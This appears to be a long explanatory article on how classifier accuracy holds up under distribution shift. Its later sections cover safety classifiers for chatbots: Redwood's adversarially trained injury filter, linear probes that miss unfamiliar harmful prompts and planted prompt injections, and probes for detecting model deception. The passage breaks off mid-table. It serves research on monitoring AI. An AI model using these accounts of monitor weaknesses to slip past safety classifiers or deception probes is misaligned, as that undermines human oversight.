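The theorem explains why a classifier can fail after a shift, and a simulation shows how its in-distribution accuracy can improve even as its out-of-distribution accuracy falls. The researchers reversed 20% of the training labels, then trained linear classifiers with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features. With more training data, the classifiers used the signal better, so in-distribution accuracy rose. But they also had more wrong labels to memorize, so they relied on more nuisance features and out-of-distribution accuracy fell. Without label noise, both accuracies rose with more data.

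In this simulation, the researchers chose the shift after training to oppose each classifier's weights. There is no reason to expect a real shift to do this. As they turned the shift away from that direction, the relation between the two accuracies gradually became positive again.

Two image experiments used shifts that weren't tailored to the trained model. In one, the task was to tell whether a coloured MNIST digit was below five, and the colour was a shortcut feature that matched the label more often in training than in the out-of-distribution test. The researchers trained networks of different sizes until each fitted every training label. Networks with better in-distribution accuracy also did better out of distribution when label noise was low, but worse when it was high.

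The other experiment used satellite images from Functional Map of the World, and the task was to name the kind of building or site shown. In 90% of the training images, the region of the world was a shortcut to the label. The researchers added label noise with a probability of 50%, trained about 400 models in various configurations, and tested them on later images.

| Training labels | Shortcut in the training data | Models fit every training label | Relation between in- and out-of-distribution accuracy |
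|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | yes | yes | negative |
| Clean | yes | yes | positive |
| Noisy | yes | no | positive, but weaker |
| Noisy | no | yes | almost none |

The reversal needed label noise, a shortcut and models that had memorized the noise. Deng's error-free training aims for that memorization, so his advice is riskiest for datasets with many wrong labels. But 50% noise is far above the error rate of any test set in the audit, and the coloured digits kept the normal relation when there was little noise. These experiments give no reason to expect a reversal on a dataset as clean as MNIST.

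### When experts disagree

Some labels are disputed because there is no clear right answer, and more careful labelling won't settle them. Zhang and colleagues describe several reasons why eye doctors label the same image differently. Sometimes a doctor overlooks a tiny lesion, which a second look can correct. But doctors also find it hard to agree on whether wasting of tissue around the optic nerve should be labelled normal or pathologic myopia, because it can be a middle stage between the two. They also disagree about whether a photograph is clear enough to grade, which is partly subjective.

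Disagreement of this kind limits how accurate a classifier can be. In the chest X-ray study that Van Calster and colleagues cite, seven radiologists made 700 judgements, of which 617 agreed with the majority. If a test took each label from one of these radiologists at random, a classifier could do no better than give the majority answer every time, which would score 88% on average (617/700). If the labels were majority votes, a classifier could score 100%, but images that split the panel four to three would count as much as unanimous ones.

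The same problem affects text. In the audit by Northcutt and colleagues, the five workers reached no majority for any answer on 552 of the 725 supposedly mislabelled film reviews. Judging whether a message is harmful should be harder than judging whether a review is favourable, because a stranger can mistake a joke between friends for a threat.

One way to handle this is to keep every vote instead of only the majority label. Suppose ten people read a message and four call it harmful. A majority vote labels it "harmless", so a filter trained on that label learns to treat it like a message that nobody called harmful. With all the votes, the filter can learn to predict 40%, and a developer who considers a missed threat much worse than a false alarm can set the flagging threshold below 40%.

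The dataset should also record who cast each vote. Four objections from the only four readers in the group the message mocks may deserve more weight than four from a mix of readers, although the share is the same. A developer can compare the filter's predicted shares with the votes of new readers. A prediction of 40% would be exactly right for this message, even though any yes-or-no answer would contradict at least four of the ten readers.

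## Experiments that test many models on changed data

Even when nobody disputes the labels, theory sets only loose limits on how well a classifier will do on changed data. Researchers can also measure this directly by testing many trained classifiers on both the original test set and data that differ in some way, then checking whether the classifiers that do better on the first also do better on the second. Large experiments in 2019 and 2021 found that they usually do. Later work found exceptions, some in medicine, and questioned whether the early experiments used the right kind of data.

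### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The mildest change is a new test set made in the same way as the old one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new pictures from the same larger collection as the original and matched the mix of search keywords within each class. Paid students had labelled the original pictures, so two graduate students on the team labelled the new ones, following the original instructions. For ImageNet, the team collected 10,000 photographs from the same website, uploaded in about the same years, and hired Mechanical Turk workers to check them, as ImageNet's makers had.

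Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the order of the models hardly changed, as these seven CIFAR-10 models show:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
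| Shake-Shake | 97.1% | 93.0% | 6 | 5 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |
| cudaconvnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |

Chance can't explain drops this large, since a test of 10,000 images is accurate to within about one point. There is also good evidence, at least for these two benchmarks, against overfitting to the test set, which the critics cited by Hardt would suspect because teams had been tuning their models on the same images for almost ten years. If overfitting were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost the least. Each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test came with about 1.7 points on the new one.

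Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates for the new ImageNet test, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) supports this explanation, reporting that changed test sets contain more images that confuse a trained network, such as those with a background typical of another class.

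The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate still rose from 1.6% to 4.5% on the new images, although the researchers had tried to change nothing. That increase would matter to a high-stakes user even if the model remained in first place.

### From a stable ranking to a line

Miller and colleagues tested the same idea on larger changes. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern image networks, and ran more than 100,000 tests. The relation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the changed data was nearly linear on the probit scale.

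The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. Accuracies of 50%, 84.1%, 97.7% and 99.87% have probits of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The probit scale stretches the region near 100%, where a gain of one percentage point can remove most of the errors.

R² measures how well a line fits, with 1 for a perfect fit:

| Training data | Changed data | Models | R² |
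|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | the rebuilt ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

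Changing a model's settings, training it longer, or varying the amount of training data from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set moved it only along the line. More data from the same source therefore improved both accuracies without changing the relation between them.

### What a gain from 99.0% to 99.9% predicts

On the probit scale, each of the seven CIFAR-10 models in the first table loses between 0.42 and 0.48 on the new images, with an average of 0.45. Subtracting this average from a better model's probit predicts its accuracy on the new images. An accuracy of 99.0% on the old test has a probit of 2.33, and subtracting 0.45 leaves 1.88, which corresponds to 97.0%. An accuracy of 99.9% has a probit of 3.09, and the same subtraction gives 99.6%. A gain of 0.9 points on the old test thus predicts a gain of 2.6 points on the new one.

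Other changes to the data give different lines. The table also includes a line on which the new probit is 0.7 times the old one, a slope that Miller and colleagues used in a simulation.

| Original accuracy | Predicted accuracy, probit falls by 0.45 | Predicted accuracy, probit shrinks to 0.7 times |
|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 97.0% | 94.8% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.5% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.5% |

Both lines rank classifiers in the same order on the original and changed data. But a classifier with 99.9% accuracy on the original data would make about one error in 240 cases on the changed data if the first line holds, and about one in 65 if the second does. If a user can tolerate one error in 10,000 on the changed data, the classifier may make only about one error in 65,000 on the original data under the first line, and one in 18 million under the second. By the rule of three, demonstrating those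 rates would take about 200,000 and 55 million error-free cases, respectively. The developer would also need labelled examples of the changed data to find out which line applies. These predictions extend the first line beyond the accuracy of the best model used to draw it.

Small differences near 100% are even less informative. At 95% confidence, ten errors on 10,000 test images are compatible with true error rates from about 0.05% to 0.18%, which correspond on the first line to error rates of 0.2% to 0.7% on the new images. A model with seven errors may therefore be no better. A high R² comes mostly from the large differences between weak and strong models, so it is compatible with no relation among the models above 99%.

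### Why there is a line, and where it breaks

Miller and colleagues offered a simple mathematical model of how a line can arise. Two classes are equally common, and each input has *d* features. The inputs of one class form a round, bell-shaped cloud centred on a point *μ*, and those of the other class form a similar cloud centred on −*μ*. Both have a standard deviation of σ in every direction. The distribution shift multiplies *μ* by α, adds a displacement of length β in a random direction, and multiplies σ by γ. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

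|probit(new accuracy) − (α/γ) · probit(old accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ) · √(2 ln(2/δ)/*d*).

For such a classifier, the probit of its accuracy is the distance from the centre of a cloud to the decision boundary, measured in standard deviations. Moving the centres and widening the clouds multiplies this distance by α/γ for every classifier, which gives a line with that slope. The random displacement hardly matters if there are many features, because a random direction is then almost perpendicular to the one the classifier uses. If β/γσ is 0.5, then with 95% probability the probit will be within 0.14 of the line for 100 features and within 0.004 for 100,000.

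The model explains why there is a line better than it explains where the line is. In the model, 50% accuracy always stays at 50%, and better classifiers lose more on the probit scale whenever the slope is below 1. But the seven CIFAR-10 classifiers all lose about the same amount on that scale. The model is also for linear classifiers with two classes, while CIFAR-10 has ten classes and most of the networks aren't linear.

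But the model did usefully predict that the linear relationship should break down if the shift changes the shape of the clouds and not just their size. R² was only 0.44 when the researchers added noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 images, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images.

The linear relation should also fail if the data happens to shift in a direction that opposes the features a classifier relies on. With noisy labels, Sanyal and colleagues could even use such a shift to make the relation negative.

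The most important exception for high-stakes uses is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals used to test whether models can detect breast cancer that has spread. The test images come from a hospital that isn't in the training data and that stains and photographs its samples differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% at the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove the variation. Randomly altering the training images reduced it a lot but didn't eliminate it.

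### When the better model does worse

On Camelyon17, the relation between accuracy at familiar hospitals and accuracy at a new one can even be negative. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) started with ten copies of a network that the dataset's makers had trained from different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each copy, using ten further seeds and one to ten passes through the training data, which produced 1,000 classifiers. Within nearly every copy, classifiers with slightly higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals tended to have lower accuracy at the new one, and the number of training passes accounted for most of the difference.

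The classifiers differed very little in accuracy at the familiar hospitals, so the researchers also used a method that trains 24 classifiers together and penalizes them for relying on the same features. These 24,000 classifiers covered a wider range of accuracies, which made the pattern obvious. In some copies, accuracy at the familiar and new hospitals rose together at first, and then accuracy at the new hospital fell while accuracy at the familiar ones kept rising.

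An earlier large study of many datasets by Florian Wenzel and co-authors found no such trade-off. Teney and colleagues reproduced that result using only part of their own data. When they kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and put all ten copies in one plot, the points formed a vertical column and the inverse pattern disappeared.

They then tried five more datasets and found inverse patterns of varying strength in four. The trade-off was clear when a language model sorted scientific abstracts from a later period by subject. In a dataset of yearbook portraits, it appeared only among the most accurate models. When the task was to predict readmission from hospital records, the two accuracies mostly rose together. Another of the five, waterbirds, is an artificial dataset whose makers reversed the link between birds and backgrounds in the test images, so an inverse relation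 is unsurprising there.

As in the ink example, a developer who keeps only the models with top test scores may discard the one that does best on changed data. Researchers who study only top-scoring models can also miss a relation between accuracy on the ordinary test and accuracy on changed data. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark with planted shortcuts, found no such relation, but every method scored 98 to 99% on the ordinary test. Teney and colleagues object that this range was too narrow to reveal one.

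They say they don't know how common inverse relations are. The trade-off on Camelyon17 is avoidable, since methods that use extra knowledge about the task have beaten their best scores at both the familiar hospitals and the new one.

### Do the benchmarks contain the dangerous change?

A linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original data and on the changed data may look reassuring only because the shortcut still works on the changed data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this is true of most of the popular benchmarks they audited.

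*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), explains the argument with a medical example. Researchers trained a model to recognize a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to use the tube as a cue. A model that depends on the tube can miss undiagnosed patients, who need the model most.

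Suppose half of the patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest tube. Detector A finds 80% of collapsed lungs, with or without a tube. Detector B finds all of those with a tube and 70% of the others, or 85% overall. At a second hospital with different scanners but the same treatment habits, B will probably score higher again, so a comparison of the two hospitals will show accuracy on the line, even though A is ten percentage points better on patients without a tube.

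A benchmark can expose B's weakness only if it breaks the link between the tube and the diagnosis. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier paper from the same research group, states more generally that the shortcut's correlation with the label must reverse, or weaken enough, in the changed data. Salaudeen and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when a benchmark meets their conditions. They also audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two standard collections for testing models on changed data, and found that most still show a line. They call these benchmarks misspecified for testing shortcuts and suggest looking for natural events that break old correlations, such as a pandemic.

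*Spawrious* makes a similar criticism of the satellite images in WILDS. Region and label are correlated in the training images, but the test images are just newer and don't reverse the correlation.

The satellite results are still good evidence that a better model will do better on newer satellite images, but they don't show what happens when a shortcut stops working. A missing line doesn't prove that a benchmark tests shortcuts, since plain noise was enough to break the line on CIFAR-10.

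Developers can also try to reduce a detector's reliance on tubes. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes an earlier detector with an AUROC of 0.92, for which about half the images of collapsed lungs showed a tube. The study's developers excluded all images with tubes, and both of their systems still scored above 0.94. This shows that a detector can score well without this shortcut, but not that the new systems are better, because the scores come from different images. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* describes another remedy, training the model on X-rays where someone has outlined the edge of the collapsed lung.

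### A rising average can hide a falling part

Averages can hide the same problem within a single benchmark. If a better model were right on every image that a weaker model gets right, it could never lose to the weaker one on any selection of images. An inverse relation therefore requires images that weaker models get right and better ones get wrong. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to look for them:

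1. Train many models on the same data and record which of the changed examples each one gets right.
2. Choose a subset size, and search for the subset of that size on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with the models' ordinary test accuracy.
3. Check the correlation with other models that played no part in the search.

They trained 710 to 4,200 models for each dataset. The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of about −0.3, their cutoff for a clear inverse relation.

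| Dataset | Changed examples | Largest inverse subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs from another collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, another new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs from a new place (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
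| Sketches, after training on other styles (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation was +0.86 across all the chest X-rays from the other hospital system, but −0.60 across the 55,000 in the subset. The better models must have outperformed the others on the remaining X-rays by enough to outweigh the subset. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, reports that models with better overall diagnoses did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity, or with conditions of the membrane around the lungs.

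These subsets aren't simply the hardest examples, since the correlation was close to zero on the examples that models most often got wrong. On random subsets, it stayed strongly positive. The inverse relation on the X-rays weakened but remained when the researchers used one family of networks for the search and another for the check.

However, the search picks examples because they depart from the line, and a hospital can't easily tell which of its patients resemble them. One category of lung-membrane conditions applied to 68% of the X-rays in the subset and 61% of the full set, so it does little to identify the subset. For the photo datasets, the researchers used AI models to describe what set the chosen images apart, but the descriptions were inconsistent. The correlation of −0.60 also doesn't measure how much accuracy the better models lose.

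### The case for trusting the average

Defenders of the line reply that a correlation that holds across hospitals, years and cameras isn't spurious in any sense that matters to a user. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute this view to Wenzel's team, who also advised practitioners who want robust models to focus on ordinary test accuracy.

In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) show that label noise makes ordinary training rely more on shortcuts, and that special training methods resist this in artificial experiments. On real benchmarks, however, those methods didn't necessarily beat ordinary training. Qiao and Low conjecture that shortcuts may do less damage in practice than in theory.

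Salaudeen and colleagues answer that a benchmark collected from the real world can contain the same bias, such as a link between occupation and gender, in both its training and test data. A model that uses the link will score well on both but still treat some people badly. The critics could also say that Qiao and Low based their conjecture on the benchmarks that the critics consider misspecified.

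The choice between these views depends partly on what the user needs to know. A hospital choosing the product that makes fewer mistakes overall can reasonably go by the average, provided its mix of patients resembles the one in the test. If missing an untreated collapsed lung is much worse than other mistakes, the hospital needs a separate test on those patients, however good the average is.

### What moves models off the line

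Researchers have tried for years to find training methods that do better on changed data than ordinary training does. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) recounts that when DomainBed compared 14 methods under the same rules, most of the early reported gains proved to come from inconsistent evaluation.

Recent training methods have brought modest gains. On PACS, models train on three styles of picture, such as photographs and cartoons, and then classify a fourth. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists an average accuracy of 83.8% for ordinary training, 81.1% for invariant risk minimization and 87.3% for the best method in its comparison. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of about 2 to 4 points from a new method on three such datasets. Ordinary training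 scores only 62.2% on PACS in that paper, almost 22 points lower than in the first, and much of the gap may exist because its experiments kept the pretrained part of the network frozen. The setup of the underlying network seems to matter far more here than the training method.

Training on broader data has worked better. Miller and colleagues tested networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned (trained further) on the task itself. These networks were more accurate on both the original and the changed data. Their results on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images fell on the usual line relating the two accuracies, but their results on the wildlife camera images fell on a different line. The researchers suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints may help with cameras in new places but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly above.

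Networks trained only on ImageNet, with no fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, lost less accuracy on the rebuilt test set than fine-tuned networks with the same original score, so they did not fall on the CIFAR-10 line. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from learning the quirks of the CIFAR-10 training set. Other researchers have found that robustness to changed data often declines during fine-tuning, even as accuracy on unchanged data rises.

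The variety of the training data seems to matter more than the amount. Teney and colleagues cite a study that attributed the unusual robustness of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, to the distribution of its training data rather than the quantity. If nearly all the cows in a dataset stand on grass, adding pictures of cows on beaches and in barns should help much more than adding pictures from the same source.

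A 2025 result fits this explanation but doesn't settle it. Salaudeen and colleagues tested models like CLIP, without further training, on the subsets that OODSelect had found. The inverse relation disappeared, with correlations ranging from +0.62 on VLCS to +1.00 on Camelyon17. The researchers warn against taking this as proof of robustness. The models had not been trained specifically on the original data, so both test sets may have been equally unfamiliar to them. Alternatively, they may have seen both during training, since many of the datasets are public.

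*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) raises the same suspicion about CLIP's high scores on the standard benchmarks and proposes a harder test with larger visual changes and new classes. If the suspicion is right, broad training data helps largely because fewer cases are new to the model. That benefits a hospital whose patients resemble some of the training examples. But to measure how such a model handles new cases, a developer needs cases that could not have been in its training data, such as X-rays taken after training ended or records that never left the hospital.

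## Classifiers that guard language models

Companies that run chatbots use safety classifiers to screen users' requests, the model's answers, or both for harmful content. Some score above 99% on held-out examples. But people ask for harmful things in new ways, and some look for wording that the classifier will miss, so it will eventually receive data unlike its test set.

### A story filter built for reliability

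One of the earliest attempts at very high reliability used a narrow task. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, describe a Redwood Research system designed to continue stories without injuring any characters. A language model takes three sentences of fan fiction and generates a fourth. A classifier estimates the probability that the new sentence introduces an injury or makes an earlier one worse. If the probability is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and the language model generates another, up to 100 times. The researchers used injuries to represent the catastrophes that a future AI system must never cause, partly because people can recognize an injury without special training.

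Contractors labelled the examples. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted. If a contractor was unsure about a training example, the researchers treated it as an injury. About 10% of the original training examples contained injuries, because the researchers had searched for stories likely to include them. For the main test they used 100,033 examples that had not been selected this way, and 2,447 of them (2.4%) contained an injury. Two people labelled each test example, and a third settled any disagreement.

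The researchers then looked for the lowest threshold that hardly affected the quality of the stories. They chose about 0.2%, so the system discarded any sentence with a higher estimated chance of containing an injury. About 0.003% of the sentences that got through contained an injury, and alyssavance compared the resulting 99.997% figure with the record of human drivers.

Dividing the two rates (0.003% by 2.4%) suggests that the classifier missed roughly 0.13% of injurious sentences, or one in 800. That is slightly too high because the filter also removed a quarter of the harmless sentences, so the missed injurious sentences make up a larger share of what is left. Correcting for this gives about 0.09%, close to the direct count of two misses among 2,447 injurious sentences.

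This classifier flagged 25.5% of the harmless sentences, so its accuracy on the test set was only about 75%, while a program that never flagged anything would have scored about 97.6%. The false alarms did little damage because the language model could write another sentence. When human raters compared filtered and unfiltered sentences, they preferred the filtered ones 49.3% of the time, and 50% would have meant no loss of quality. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless questions would probably lose its users, so most safety classifiers can't use such a strict threshold.

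Two misses are also too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as one in 390. The labels add some doubt, since the first two labellers disagreed about 391 examples. If both overlooked an injury and the classifier let it through, that miss counted as a correct answer.

### Looking for failures on purpose

The 0.003% figure applies to randomly chosen stories. Ziegler and colleagues also paid contractors to look for injurious sentences that the classifier would miss, then added these to the training data and retrained the classifier, a method known as adversarial training. Over three rounds they added almost 19,000 examples, most of them automatic paraphrases of earlier ones.

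Contractors using software designed for the search took 13 minutes on average to find a failure before adversarial training, and 26 minutes after all three rounds. Without the software, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. The later classifiers also caught most of the failures that contractors had found in the earlier ones, so fixing old failures didn't seem to create many new ones.

Redwood Research estimated that finding one failure by random sampling would require labelling 30,000 examples, at a cost of about $10,000. A contractor looking for failures could find one in thirteen minutes, at a cost of about $8. A very low failure rate on ordinary stories therefore offered little protection against someone looking for failures, and adversarial training only doubled the time that person needed.

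On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no measurable difference. Each of the four versions of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries, too few to tell the versions apart. Because its threshold was strict, the classifier already caught nearly all the injuries before adversarial training began.

The team later added a note to its original announcement calling the tone "overly positive", and Daniel Ziegler described the results as "a little bit disappointing" in Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. The team had aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, but it "fell well short", according to Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. After publication, one team member took about 40 minutes to find a sentence describing a sudden, gruesome death that the classifier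 rated as having only a 0.10% chance of injury.

Redwood Research thinks several of its own choices could explain the weak results, so it doesn't regard them as proof that adversarial training can't work. The classifier was small, with 304 million parameters, and it hadn't learned much from the failures it was trained on. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it let through more than 99% of new examples of the same kind, although most such examples contained injuries. Contractors had mostly submitted borderline cases, so the training data contained few blatant ones. The team also retrained the classifier only once while collecting the last set of failures, which let contractors repeat tactics that had already worked.

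The doubling of search time may overstate how much the classifier improved. The team suspected that it had learned to recognize signs that contractors had written an example and to classify such examples more cautiously, without getting better at recognizing injuries in general. If so, the contractors' style was a shortcut feature, and a different group of people might have found failures as quickly as before.

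### How a linear probe works

The injury classifier is a separate language model that has to process each text itself. A linear probe needs much less computation because it reuses calculations that the guarded model has already made. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, each list contains 4,096 numbers.

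Developers train and use a probe as follows:

1. Run harmless and harmful prompts through the language model and record the activations at one layer, either for the last token or averaged over all tokens.
2. Find a weight for each of the numbers so that the weighted total tends to be high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. The language model itself doesn't change.
3. Choose a threshold using other labelled prompts.
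4. In use, compute the total for each new prompt and flag the prompt if the result is above the threshold.

In symbols, the score is σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where *x* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and the function σ converts any total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a model had only two activations, with weights of 3 and −2 and a constant of −1. A prompt with activations of 2 and 0.5 would have a total of 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 and a score of 0.98. A prompt with activations of 0.5 and 1 would have a total of −1.5 and a score of 0.18.

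This method assumes that a language model trained on much of the internet already represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so a simple classifier only has to find it. Near-perfect scores on held-out prompts seem to support this. Three recent studies tested whether the scores carry over to other data.

### One harmless dataset and one harmful dataset

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained each probe on one dataset of harmless instructions and one of harmful requests. On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98% for all seven language models. They then tested the probes on three other datasets. The table shows four of their 14 probes, including the best and worst on the unfamiliar harmful prompts.

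| Language model | Harmful training data | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

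Wang and colleagues describe falls in accuracy of 15 to 99 points. Accuracy dropped by 56 to 99 points on unfamiliar harmful prompts, but by only 4 to 21 points on unfamiliar harmless ones. The probes mostly called unfamiliar prompts harmless, and missing a harmful prompt is the more dangerous error for a safety classifier. Using larger language models or taking the activations from a different layer didn't solve the problem.

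The training data made this outcome likely because anything that distinguished the two datasets also predicted the label, as with the blood samples from older patients and university students.

Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned, first by training a classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It scored between 84% and 100% on held-out prompts from the same datasets, usually above 95%, so a high score on these datasets requires little understanding of harm.

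Next, the researchers had a language model replace the harmful content of requests with something innocent while keeping the grammar, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these rewritten prompts as harmless. When the researchers paraphrased the innocent requests, the probes classified 83% to 100% as harmless. They concluded that the probes depended on the typical phrasing of the harmful datasets.

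Probes that flag a request for bread are clearly responding to something other than harm. The paraphrase result is weaker evidence. Similar probes had called most unfamiliar text harmless, so these probes might have passed the paraphrases only because the wording was unfamiliar. Paraphrased harmful requests would be a better test.

Single words could also cause false positives. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

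When the researchers asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were harmful, the answers were correct at least 96.5% of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench. These public datasets may have been in the models' training data, which would make the test easier. Still, the result suggests that the models contained relevant information that the probes didn't use.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

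Training on a single pair of datasets can easily produce a bad probe. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gave probes a fairer test by combining 18 datasets, which contained about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included direct requests for harmful information, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material the model reads, such as an email.

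Fomin compared two ways of testing. In ordinary cross-validation, a developer randomly splits the pooled prompts into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been used for testing. Prompts from every dataset therefore appear in both the training and test data. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the developer trains on all the datasets except one and tests on that one, repeating this for each dataset. The second method is closer to what happens when a new kind of prompt arrives.

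| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, whole datasets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The gaps range from about 8 to 17 points. For Llama, the chance that the probe ranks a random harmless prompt above a random malicious one rises from about one in 250 to one in 11. Performance falls much less than Wang and colleagues found, although the two studies used different measures. Llama's AUROC of 0.912 still means the probe has learned something useful about attacks absent from its training data.

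Results for individual datasets varied widely around the average. On one called safeguard, the Llama probe was 97.9% accurate when its training data included other prompts from the same dataset and 96.7% accurate when it didn't. On another, jayavibhav, leaving those prompts out lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 69.1%. The choice of language model also mattered. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of attacks on AI agents that use tools, without having trained on any of them. The same method applied to the smallest Qwen model caught none.

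Eleven of the 17 test datasets (Fomin had merged two of the original 18) were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognizing the dataset was enough to label their prompts correctly. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations with 86% to 97% accuracy, depending on how Fomin represented the activations. But single-class datasets can't explain the whole accuracy gap, because the gap was still 12.5 points on a group of five datasets that contained both classes.

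Fomin then looked for individual shortcut features. He used a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable features, trained a classifier on them, and retrained it with each dataset left out to check whether each feature kept its weight. Of the 50 most influential features for Llama, 14 lost more than half their weight when some dataset was left out. But removing all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features compensated for their loss. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

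He also removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points on average, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Information about where a prompt came from seems to overlap with information about whether it is malicious, so developers can't simply delete the first without losing some of the second. None of the seven standard remedies that Fomin tested closed the gap, and the best added 0.7 points of accuracy.

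The Llama probe still caught more injections planted in outside material than two alternatives did, though it caught fewer direct harmful requests. Fomin set the probe's threshold so that it flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts, close to the 3.0% for LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta. The probe caught 65% of direct requests, compared with 97% for LlamaGuard, and 53% of planted injections, compared with 27%. When Fomin asked Llama itself to judge the prompts, it caught 86% of the direct requests but only 7% of the planted injections. Wang and colleagues' excellent results from asking models directly therefore don't extend to every kind of attack.

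### Probes for deception

Some researchers train probes to detect whether a model is lying. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested such probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google. In the main dataset, the model answers each of 1,000 factual questions twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to lie. A second dataset uses role-play, and the third contains answers that contradict what the model appears to believe.

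Probes tested on the factual questions they were trained for reached an AUROC of 0.998 to 1.000, depending on model size. The table shows the results when Kumar trained a probe for the largest model on one dataset and tested it on another.

| Trained on | Tested on factual lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
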